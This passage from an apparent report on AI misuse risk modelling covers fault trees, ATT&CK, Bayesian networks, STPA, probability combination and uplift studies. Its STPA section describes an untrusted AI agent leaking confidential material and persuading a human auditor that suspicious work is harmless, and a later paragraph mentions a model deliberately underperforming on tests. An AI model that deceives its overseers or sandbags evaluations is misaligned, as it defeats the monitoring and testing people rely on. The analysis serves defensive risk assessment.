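Security specialists who want something more general often start from a standard list of stages. The best known is Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into an ordered series of stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. A defender who breaks the chain at any stage stops the attack, so in fault-tree terms the chain is a single AND gate. This makes the model easy to explain and its stage probabilities easy to multiply, and Rodriguez and colleagues used it to organise their study of how AI changes the cost of attacks. But a chain cannot represent alternative routes, and real intruders skip stages, repeat them and take them in a different order.

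ATT&CK is looser and much larger. MITRE (2026), the American research organisation that maintains it, describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, based on observations of real attacks. A tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it. According to the October 2026 edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' computer systems.

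Murray and colleagues chose ATT&CK over the kill chain because ATT&CK can describe both a hobbyist's short attack and a state's long operation. Its tactics have no fixed order, and an attacker can use one several times. Few attacks need all of them, so the researchers keep only the necessary ones for each scenario. They often assume that preparatory tactics always succeed, since an attacker who fails at them never starts the attack, and they account for those failures by lowering the estimated number of attempts per year. When an attacker uses the same tactic several times, experts give one probability for all the uses together.

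For some tactics, they model individual techniques and join them with a gate. Besides AND and OR, they use a CHOICE gate for cases where any one technique is enough but the attacker can try only one. In the abstract attack, an OR gate between B and C gives a success probability of 0.056. If the attacker has to choose, the probability is 0.04 through B or 0.02 through C. An OR gate would then overstate the risk by at least 40 per cent, and the analyst would also have to specify how the attacker chooses.

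ATT&CK gives analysts a shared vocabulary, but they have to supply the gates and probabilities themselves. Like any list of past attacks, it lacks methods that nobody has used yet. The October 2026 release added both techniques that rely on AI and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The categories also change. Murray and colleagues worked with 14 tactics, and MITRE has since split one of them, Defense Evasion, in two (*Updates*, April 2026). The researchers sometimes left this tactic out to avoid double counting, so anyone updating their models would have to check for double counting again.

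### Bayesian networks

A tree shows how events combine, but it has no natural way to represent a condition that affects several of them at once, such as whether the attacker uses a capable AI model. In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a table giving its probability for each combination of values of the nodes pointing to it. A computer can use these tables to calculate the probability of any node given what is known about the others.

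The simplest network for the abstract attack has arrows from B and C to a node for the middle stage, and from A, the middle stage and D to the goal. The tables for the last two nodes just repeat the OR and AND gates, and the answer is 0.056 again. So far the network adds nothing. Now add a node for whether the attacker uses a capable model, with arrows to A and D, and suppose that half of attackers do. The invented numbers below keep the average chance of success at every step the same as before:

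| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Whole attack | 0.098 | 0.025 |

One diagram now gives both a baseline and a figure with AI, and it shows which steps account for the difference. The average over all attackers is 0.062, a little above 0.056, because attackers who succeed at A are now more likely to succeed at D. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. An investigator who knew only that an attack had succeeded would put the chance that the attacker used the model at about 80 per cent (0.098 out of 0.098 + 0.025).

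These numbers measure the effect of AI only if attackers with and without the model are otherwise alike. If skilled groups are the first to adopt it, part of the gap between the columns is due to their skill. The analyst should then add a node for skill, with arrows to AI use and to the steps.

Murray and colleagues build their cyberattack models as Bayesian networks. Scores on two benchmarks are the starting nodes, and arrows lead from them to the success of each tactic, the number of attackers and the damage. The probability of a successful attack is a product in which each step depends on the ones before it:

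P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

The vertical line means "given that". The researchers reason that, because every step is necessary, each term can depend on the previous step alone, so they ask experts only for the probability of each step given the one before it. This shortcut is sound if the experts take "the previous step succeeded" to mean that the whole attack has survived so far. It greatly reduces the number of estimates needed and still allows the forward calculation, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot use the networks to answer other questions, such as how likely one tactic is to have worked if another did.

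Touzet and colleagues like Bayesian networks because the arrows expose an analyst's assumptions to criticism, but they warn that the choice of arrows is itself a strong assumption and hard to validate. The probability tables can also grow quickly; for example, a node with five yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs 32 probabilities. The arrows cannot form a loop, so if attackers and defenders react to each other, the analyst has to draw separate nodes for each round.

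### STPA: control loops instead of chains

Some safety engineers think chains of events have a more fundamental problem. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases mentioned earlier, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so checking the parts one at a time cannot establish it. Parts can all work as designed and still cause harm together. Touzet and colleagues conclude from this that an analyst cannot simply add up separate probabilities of failure.

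Feedback is the clearest example of what a fault tree can leave out. Suppose an AI company uses a filter to block accounts that make suspicious requests. Blocked users learn what counts as suspicious and rephrase their next request, so the company sees fewer alarms and its staff conclude that the filter is working. The probability that the filter fails changes with each round, partly because of how the company interprets the drop in alarms, but a fault tree would represent the whole process as one event, "filter fails", with one probability.

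STPA, which Leveson and John Thomas set out in a handbook in 2018, starts from the controls. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. Define the losses that nobody would accept and the hazards that could lead to them. (In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions.)
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, to whom, and what information comes back.
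3. Go through every command and look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because giving it causes harm, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or not long enough.
4. Work out why each unsafe control action might happen.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) had already turned STPA into a guideline for examining how organisations develop and operate AI systems. Mylius applied STPA to a more specific case, taken from a draft safety case by Korbak and colleagues. In this case, an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy, and oversees it with monitoring software, a human auditor and a team that can shut it down. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then concentrated on one loss, that of intellectual property, and one hazard, the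 agent sending confidential material to outsiders. He listed the related unsafe control actions and traced four of them to their causes.

Only some of the causes were technical. In one scenario, the security team detects a theft in progress but delays the shutdown because managers want an urgent project finished and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another, the software orders a reset of the agent's memory, but a bug makes the reset fail, and nobody has arranged to check whether it worked. In a third, the agent persuades the auditor that suspicious work is harmless, which requires both a channel to the auditor and an auditor who can be persuaded.

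Mylius says that addressing these causes would strengthen the draft safety case, which was not meant to be exhaustive. He does not claim that only STPA could have found them, and nobody ran a second method on the same case for comparison. The best evidence for STPA in his paper is a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight and concerned the reliability of an online service.

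Mylius's case is not an example of misuse, because the agent acts without a human who wants the theft. Touzet and colleagues sketch a case of misuse in which an automated filter approves a dangerous request because a user has disguised it, and the staff who could overrule the filter act too late. Here STPA can direct attention to the defenders, their incentives and their mistaken beliefs about their own safeguards, which the trees tend to leave out. Its assumption of worst-case conditions also suits an intelligent opponent, who will try to bring those conditions about.

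STPA does not estimate how likely any of this is. Mylius accepts that the method is qualitative, but replies that numbers may mislead anyway when the event has no precedent. That is a fair reply if the aim is to find weaknesses, but it helps less when a developer has to choose which of several dozen weaknesses to fix first, or a regulator has to compare the remaining risk with a limit. An analyst could enter the causes found with STPA as events in a fault tree or a Bayesian network, which would at least reduce the number of missing branches.

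STPA also needs a controller. When people use a model through a company's website, the company can refuse requests, close accounts and watch for patterns. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and the company can't control how they use it. An STPA would then have to start further along the pathway, with whoever controls the materials an attacker needs or defends the target.

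## How probabilities combine along a pathway

The probability that an attempt completes a pathway is the product of the conditional probabilities of its steps, where each is the chance of completing that step given that the attempt has completed every earlier one. Analysts who multiply other numbers, such as each step's average success rate, can be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

### The chain rule

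Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on a pathway with three steps. Of these, 400 complete the first step, 200 of the 400 go on to complete the second, and 50 of the 200 complete the third. The share of attempts that succeed is

50/1,000 = (400/1,000) × (200/400) × (50/200) = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05.

The 400 and the 200 cancel, so the equation holds whatever their values. With more steps, it becomes the chain rule of probability, the formula given earlier for Bayesian networks. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), and holds whether or not the steps are independent.

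Suppose the 600 attempts that failed the first step had gone on to the second anyway, and only 60 had completed it. The second step's success rate over all 1,000 attempts would then be 260/1,000, or 0.26. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.26 would suggest that about 10 per cent of attempts complete both steps, when the correct figure is 20 per cent. Attackers who get past the first step tend to be better than average, so an expert who pictures an average attacker at the second step will underestimate the success rate.

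The error can also make an estimate too high. A break-in that sets off an alarm makes the next step harder for the intruder than it would be for an employee who was already inside. An expert who has the employee in mind will overestimate the intruder's chance of completing that step.

### When a few attackers are good at everything

The gap grows quickly with the number of steps. Imagine a pathway with five steps and two kinds of attacker, who make equally many attempts. One attacker in ten is skilled and succeeds at each step with probability 0.9. The rest succeed at each step with probability 0.1. The average success rate at every step is

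0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18,

and 0.18⁵ is about 0.00019, or one success in 5,300 attempts. But a skilled attacker completes all five steps with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and an unskilled one with probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. The true average is

0.1 × 0.59 + 0.9 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.059,

or one success in 17 attempts. The product of the averages is too low by a factor of about 310.

The chain rule gives the right answer if the analyst uses the right factors. Each step filters out unskilled attackers, so the success rate rises along the pathway:

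| Step | Skilled share of the attempts that get this far | Chance of completing this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.90 |

The probabilities in the last column multiply to 0.059. They also show why an expert has to consider the whole history. Someone who knew only that the attacker had completed the previous step would answer 0.5 for each of steps 2 to 5, and the product would be 0.011, less than a fifth of the correct value. Murray and colleagues treat each step's probability as conditional on success at the previous steps. However, in their standard prompt for language models that stand in for experts, they ask for the average success rate across attempts that vary in the attackers' skill and the targets' defences. The fixed wording does not mention earlier steps, although it leaves a space for assumptions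 about each one.

Differences between targets have the same effect as differences between attackers. A hospital that neglects one defence has probably neglected others, so an attacker who gets past the first is more likely to get past the next.

Dependence has the opposite effect when the steps are alternatives. If the five steps were five routes to the same goal and the attacker could try them all, treating them as independent would give a 63 per cent chance that at least one works. The correct chance for the mixed group is 47 per cent, because an unskilled attacker who fails at one route will probably fail at the others. An analyst who ignores differences in skill will therefore tend to underestimate the chance that a long chain succeeds and overestimate how much an attacker gains from having several options.

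### Ways to represent dependence

To estimate how often a whole pathway succeeds, the analyst must consider how the steps are related, as well as each step's average success rate. Five steps that each succeed in 18 per cent of attempts could all succeed together in 18 per cent of attempts, or in none.

Calculating the result for each group of attackers separately and averaging at the end is often enough. The average should weight each group by its share of attempts, which may differ from its share of attackers. Murray and colleagues do much of this by fixing the type of attacker for each scenario, although skill still varies within a type. In the five-step example, nearly all successes come from the skilled tenth. If the true share were a twentieth, the risk would fall by half, so the analyst needs a good estimate of how many attackers are skilled.

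A node for skill in a Bayesian network gives the same result, and the network can include several shared causes. Murray and colleagues use this approach for causes they can name. They leave out some other connections, including one between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people. For example, there might be either 10 attackers who each succeed with probability 0.1 or 100 who each succeed with probability 0.5, with both cases equally likely. If each attacker makes one attempt, the expected number of successes is (1 + 50) / 2 = 25.5. Multiplying the average number of attackers, 55, by the average probability, 0.3, ignores this connection and gives only 16.5.

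Estimates can also be wrong together because they rely on the same evidence. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on its test scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if a risk model included the probability of this happening, that probability would matter more than any other parameter.

When the analyst knows that quantities move together but can't say why, a copula offers another way to connect them. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies copulas to processes in which AI replaces some of the stages. The method rests on Sklar's theorem, which says that any joint distribution of several variables can be written as

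F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)).

Each Fᵢ is the distribution of one variable on its own, and converts a value into a rank, such as "higher than 95 per cent of cases". The copula C describes how the ranks depend on one another. An analyst can therefore estimate the cost of each stage separately, and then choose a copula in which very high costs tend to occur together or one in which they don't.

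Choosing the right copula is the main difficulty. Two copulas can give similar results in ordinary cases and very different ones in extreme cases, where there is the least data to choose between them. Perrier's worked example is a delivery business with three stages, and a company can collect data on late parcels. For misuse, analysts would usually have to guess the strength of the connection too. Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas for cascading failures but warn that the right one can be hard to select, and Murray and colleagues decided against them for simplicity. If analysts can name the shared cause, that is usually better, because other people can then dispute the explanation as well as the number.

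### Many attempts

An attack that nearly always fails can still be likely to happen if enough people try it. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 1,000 independent attempts has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The expected number of successes is one, but the chance of at least one is below 100 per cent because some sets of 1,000 attempts produce two or more and others produce none.

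The formula fails if the same unknown affects every attempt. Suppose the 0.1 per cent comes from an analyst's doubts about a method. The analyst sees a 10 per cent chance that it works one time in a hundred, for anybody, and a 90 per cent chance that it cannot work at all. The expected number of successes in 1,000 attempts is still one, but the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent. If the method does work, there will probably be around ten successes. If the analyst had instead known that one attacker in ten could use the method, and that each attacker would try once, the formula's answer of 63 per cent would have been right. The per-attempt probability is the same in both cases, so an analyst who reports only that number leaves out whether the attempts share the unknown, which a government would need to know.

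Learning by attackers, by contrast, raises the overall chance of success. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, give about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success. If attackers learn from each failure, as in the example by Touzet and colleagues, and their chance rises steadily from 0.1 to 2 per cent over the hundred attempts, the overall chance is about 65 per cent. Defenders also learn from failed attempts, which would lower that figure.

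### Do long chains make estimates too low?

Some critics think that analysts should not break an event into many stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the reference site Arbital, sets out this argument, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Its main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75 per cent.

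The article places the mistake in the later stages, because if Trump had already won four times, he would probably be a strong candidate. It doesn't claim that 2 per cent was necessarily a bad forecast in August. It gives several reasons why multiplied estimates come out too low. People forget to condition on earlier successes, or adjust too little for them. They treat optional stages as necessary. They prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so any event looks unlikely after enough stages. And a sceptic who wants a low answer can keep adding stages. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

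The chain rule is a mathematical identity, so the dispute is about whether people can supply the right numbers. Some experimental evidence suggests that they condition too weakly. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, compared what people think after learning a fact with what they think after merely supposing it. In one experiment, 60 students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won (or lost) particular states in the 1992 presidential election. Students with no other information gave an average of 0.51. The average was barely higher, at 0.53, among those asked to suppose that he had won (or lost) another state, but it was 0.64 among those who saw on a website that he really had.

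An expert who estimates a late step on a misuse pathway is in the same position as the students who supposed. Clinton had won both or lost both in 60 per cent of the pairs of states, so the supposers' 0.53 was too low and the learners' 0.64 slightly too high. If experts' estimates were too low by the same proportion as the supposers' at four successive steps, the final estimate would be about 40 per cent too low, a much smaller error than the one in the mixed-skill example. The evidence is mixed, though. In two earlier experiments with decks of cards, Zhao and colleagues found that supposing made people less accurate, but their average estimate was no lower.

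jefftk (2016), one of the people Yudkowsky criticized, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He had used a chain of stages to estimate how likely it was that future doctors could revive people frozen after death. He said that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier stages, and that he knew of no plausible alternative route to include. He conceded that people should take such predictions less seriously because it is very hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen. But he argued that two examples do not show that a method usually fails. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete each stage on the way to a purchase, and in his view this works much better than guessing the final figure directly.

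The business example supports a narrower claim than the one he makes. A shop can count the customers who reach each stage and the share who go on, so it can calculate conditional probabilities from data. A cyber analyst can do something similar where investigators have followed many real intrusions from start to finish. Nobody has such counts for the later steps of a catastrophe that has never happened.

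Other research suggests that detail makes estimates too high. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of them alone. In one of their studies, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year, and another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although every case that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe.

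Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, holds that an event usually seems more likely when its description names the different ways it could happen. For example, people's separate estimates of the probability of death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes tend to add up to more than other people's estimate for "natural causes". In the car-repair experiments described earlier, the researchers found much the same effect when they split one branch of a diagram into two.

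These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Someone who reads a detailed attack scenario and judges it as a whole will probably overestimate its likelihood. If the same person instead gives a probability for each of ten necessary steps and an analyst multiplies them, the result may be too low. An analyst who lists many alternative routes and combines their probabilities may overestimate the total probability. A fault tree can contain both of the last two errors, with underestimates at its AND gates and overestimates at its OR gates, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

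Experts' preference for middling probabilities can make the estimate for a pathway too low or too high. If ten steps each have a true probability of 0.9 and an expert gives 0.8 for each, the estimate falls from 35 to 11 per cent. But catastrophic pathways may contain a step that almost nobody can complete. If the true probability of that step is one in 100,000 and the expert is reluctant to go below one in a thousand, the expert will overstate the probability of the whole pathway a hundredfold. Breaking the pathway into stages at least lets readers see which step that number came from.

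It therefore makes sense to ask for an estimate of the whole pathway as well as of each step, preferably from different people. If the whole-pathway estimate and the combined step estimates differ by a factor of ten, at least one is badly wrong. The analyst can first check whether every step is necessary and whether the experts estimated each step for attackers who would have completed the earlier ones.

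### Simulation, ignorance and chance

Experts rarely offer a single number with confidence. They may think a step succeeds about half the time but consider anything from 20 to 90 per cent plausible. Monte Carlo simulation carries these ranges through to the final result. The analyst chooses a distribution to match each range. A computer then draws one value from each distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

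Running a simulation is safer than multiplying everyone's central guess. Take two independent steps whose success probabilities are uncertain. Each could be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.6, and the three values are equally likely. The median for each step is 0.5, so the product of the medians is 0.25. But there are nine equally likely combinations, and their products, in order, are

0.01, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.36.

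The median of the nine products is the fifth value, 0.06, about a quarter of the product of the medians. The product is small whenever either step has the value 0.1, which happens in five of the nine combinations, although each step has that value only a third of the time. Means are easier to combine. Each step has a mean of 0.4, and the mean of the nine products is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The means can be multiplied this way only because the two steps are independent.

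Disagreement among experts creates dependence between steps too. Suppose one expert gives 0.9 for each of five steps and another gives 0.1. Averaging the two at each step and then multiplying gives 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Multiplying each expert's own numbers first and then averaging gives about 30 per cent. Murray and colleagues preserve this dependence by taking all the values in each simulated run from one randomly chosen expert, so a pessimistic expert's estimate for one step stays paired with that expert's estimates for the rest.

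The meaning of the spread in the results depends on what the computer varied. Some uncertainty is ignorance, which more evidence could reduce (specialists call it epistemic). The rest is chance variation (aleatory), which would remain even if the analyst knew every probability exactly. Suppose the analyst knows that an average of one attack per century will succeed and that each successful attack will kill 1,000 people. The only uncertainty left is chance variation. The expected harm is 10 deaths a year, but about 99 years in 100 will have no deaths and the other will have at least 1,000.

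Murray and colleagues vary only what the experts don't know, so in the case just described, every run of such a simulation would return 10 deaths. If their method yields a 10 per cent chance of losses above $1 billion a year, that is the chance that the average yearly loss is above $1 billion. The chance that next year's loss exceeds that sum could be higher or lower. They left a fuller method for later work. It draws a set of probabilities in an outer loop, then simulates many possible years for each set in an inner loop.

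Touzet and colleagues relate this to a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, which runs from level 0, where the analyst only identifies the hazard, to level 5. At level 4 the analyst draws one risk curve that combines uncertainty from ignorance with uncertainty from chance. At level 5 there is a separate curve for each set of assumptions or each expert, and readers can see from the distance between the curves how much of the uncertainty is due to ignorance. A regulator could treat wide gaps between the curves as a reason to fund more research, and a high risk that everyone agrees on as a reason to act.

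### When rare cases dominate the average

The last factor in the calculation, the harm from a successful attack, usually varies far more than the others. A probability can't exceed 1, but one attack may kill ten people and another a million. Suppose 999 successful attacks in 1,000 kill 10 people each and the remaining one kills a million. The median is 10 deaths and the mean is about 1,010, almost all of it from the worst case. There is about a 90 per cent chance that records of 100 such attacks would not include that case, and an estimate based on those records would then put the mean at 10.

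A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are rare but not negligible. A common example is the power law, where the chance of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to x^(−α). The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. The worst 1 per cent of events cause about 5 per cent of the total damage when α is 3, and 46 per cent when α is 1.2. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite unless the analyst caps the possible harm, for instance at the size of the population, in which case the mean depends on the cap.

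Perrier suggests a way to add a heavy tail when there is no data on extreme failures. The analyst starts with a distribution from a similar process without AI, and assumes that with a small probability ε the outcome comes from a heavy-tailed distribution instead:

F(x) = (1 − ε) × F_ordinary(x) + ε × F_extreme(x).

Experts choose ε and the heaviness of the tail, and revise both as incidents accumulate. In the example above, doubling ε from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 would double the mean, but doubling the deaths in an ordinary attack would raise it by only 1 per cent. ε therefore has the most influence on the result, even though nobody can check it.

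Because the mean is so fragile, Perrier also reports two measures from finance. Value at risk is the level that losses stay within with a given probability, and expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases beyond that level. In the example, the 99 per cent value at risk is 10 deaths because the catastrophe has a probability below 1 per cent, so an analyst who reported only this figure would miss it. The expected shortfall for the worst 1 per cent of cases is about 100,000 deaths.

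Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when tails are heavy. Their experts give a range for the average harm, not for the harm from individual attacks, so each expert has to account for the worst cases mentally. They also fit a damage distribution with a fixed maximum, which no simulated run can exceed. They recommend modelling tail risks separately. An analyst of catastrophic misuse would probably have to start with that separate model, since tail risks may account for most of the expected harm.

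## Bottlenecks and uplift: what AI changes at each step

Uplift is how much better an attacker performs with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. As in the earlier example of planning and execution, even a large uplift at one step adds little risk when attackers almost always fail at another.

### Uplift compared with what

A figure for uplift means little unless the researchers say what the people without the AI system had instead, which in biology is usually the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could use language models had 4.16 times the odds of answering computer-based biology tasks correctly, compared with novices who had only the internet. Their accuracy was about 3.4 times as high, at just over 17 per cent compared with about 5 per cent. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the 3.4 figure is the right one for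 a risk model that multiplies probabilities.

Researchers can also compare AI with human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found models significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts for troubleshooting laboratory experiments, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. That comparison matters for a novice who could otherwise ask an expert. Most attackers probably could not find one or would not dare to ask, so the internet is the better comparison for them.

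Comparing a new model only with those already on the market, as a developer may prefer to do, can hide a large increase in risk. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since an attacker who cannot use one model will try another. But suppose each of five successive models raises attackers' chance of success by 30 per cent over the last. No single release looks dramatic, yet the fifth model gives attackers 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7 times their original chance. Marginal risk, measured from a baseline with little or no AI, includes the whole increase.

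The market comparison also changes quickly. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes AISI tests in which two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models from four to five months earlier on 70 cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025. A capability that only one company can offer may therefore be available to any attacker half a year later.

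### Five ways to add risk

AI can raise each of the four factors in the equation given earlier: the number of attackers, how many attempts they make, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. It can also add risk by opening a new route to the same harm.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) divides uplift more coarsely. Capability uplift means better skills, which let more people launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift means greater scale and speed. The paper treats the new threats from autonomous systems as a third category. The first category combines better performance with a larger number of attackers, and a risk model has to separate these two effects because they can move the success rate in opposite directions.

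Suppose ten experienced groups each make one attempt a year and succeed 10 per cent of the time, so that one attack a year succeeds on average. A new model doesn't help them, but it brings in 90 newcomers who each make one attempt a year and succeed 2 per cent of the time. Successful attacks rise from 1 to 2.8 a year on average, but the average success rate falls from 10 to 2.8 per cent, so someone who tracked only the success rate would conclude that attackers were getting worse.

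### A chain with one hard step

Take a pathway with four steps that succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.5, each given success at the steps before it. The whole pathway succeeds with probability

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.018.

Doubling any one of the four probabilities would double their product, but some cannot double because a probability cannot exceed 1. The first can rise by only a ninth, while the third can rise twentyfold.

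| Step | Probability of success | Largest possible increase | Whole pathway if this step always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 times | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.25 times | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 20 times | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 times | 0.036 |

Step 3 is the bottleneck because it leaves the most room for improvement. One extra percentage point there also adds 0.0036 to the probability of the whole pathway, 18 times as much as one extra point at step 1.

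Help from AI would be most dangerous at the bottleneck, but the easiest place to stop an attack may be another step. A defender who halves the success rate of any step, not just the bottleneck, halves the risk.

If a model raises step 3 from 0.05 to 0.9, the pathway succeeds with probability 0.324, and further progress at step 3 can raise that only to 0.36. Step 4, at 0.5, is the new bottleneck. Perfecting step 4 would have added 0.018 to the probability of success before the change and would add 0.324 after it. The same improvement at step 4 now adds 18 times as much because step 3 improved. A developer who correctly judged help with step 4 to be a minor concern last year may need to reassess it, even if the model has not changed at that step.

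This also makes it hard to divide marginal risk between capabilities. Starting from 0.018, raising step 3 to 0.9 adds 0.306 and perfecting step 4 adds 0.018, for a combined 0.324 if each change is made separately. Making both changes together adds 0.63, so nearly half of the increase occurs only when both are made. If two companies' models supplied the two capabilities, each company could truthfully say that its model alone would have added much less than the total.

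A low probability of success is also less of an obstacle if the attacker can try again. If attempts at step 3 are independent and a failure loses only time, a 5 per cent chance of success means 20 tries on average. An attacker with enough money and patience will get through, so the main limit is the time and money the tries take. AI that halves the time per try then helps as much as AI that doubles the chance of success. This is a reason to measure bottlenecks by the time and money needed to get past them.

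### Bottlenecks as shares of cost

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger of frontier AI in cyberattacks is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to need scarce expertise or a lot of time. They propose tracking these costs the way statisticians track inflation, using a regularly updated "basket" of typical attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) similarly argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what states achieve strategically with cyber operations, and that AI will relieve it.

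Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven common types of attack, from phishing to attacks through previously unknown software flaws, after examining databases of past incidents and more than 12,000 instances in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks. The attempts to use AI showed which phases attackers wanted help with, but not which phases were hard.

Rodriguez and colleagues drew up a list of likely bottlenecks from detailed reconstructions of breaches by the security company Mandiant. They then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 very damaging attacks since 2010, including NotPetya and the 2020 SolarWinds espionage operation. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much other spending a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI tools. The experts then reviewed one another's estimates. The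 researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that accounts for at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives (the final theft or damage) | 5 | 17.6% |
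| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The shares add up to about 100 per cent, so they seem to be averages over all 13 attacks. In so small a sample, one case can change an average greatly. The average cost of the phase in the third row was $525,000 with SolarWinds and $16,500 without it.

By this definition every attack has a bottleneck, because one of seven phases must take at least a seventh of the cost, and the 13 attacks had between two and three each on average. The effect of relieving one is also different from the effect in a chain of probabilities, because costs add up instead of multiplying. If a phase takes a share s of the cost and AI makes it k times cheaper, the new cost of the attack, as a fraction of the old, is

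1 − s + s/k.

If weaponization became free, the average attack would still cost about 64 per cent as much as before, so a fixed budget would pay for about one and a half times as many attacks. Exploitation and delivery now each make up just under 10 per cent of the cost on average. Their shares would rise above that threshold, even though neither step had become harder.

The cost approach gives defenders something they can estimate from real cases, and it readily accounts for throughput. However, all 13 cases were attacks that someone had carried out, so a phase that stops most attackers may look cheap because the records cover only those who got through it. The approach also assumes an expert attacker, so analysts who are worried about novices need evidence about them. A phase that takes an expert three days may be impossible for a novice, whatever their budget, and it would then be the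 novice's bottleneck even if it accounts for 2 per cent of the expert's costs.

In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 exercises chosen to match the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. They concluded that AI at the time mainly increased the speed and scale of attackers' work and did not give them breakthrough capabilities. Tests of later models have since made this result out of date.

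### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-participant laboratory trial that the CSIS essay cites. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants laboratory methods, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

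The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success about a quarter as likely or about 2.6 times as likely. With numbers this small, even ten successes in the AI group against five in the internet group would not have been statistically significant.

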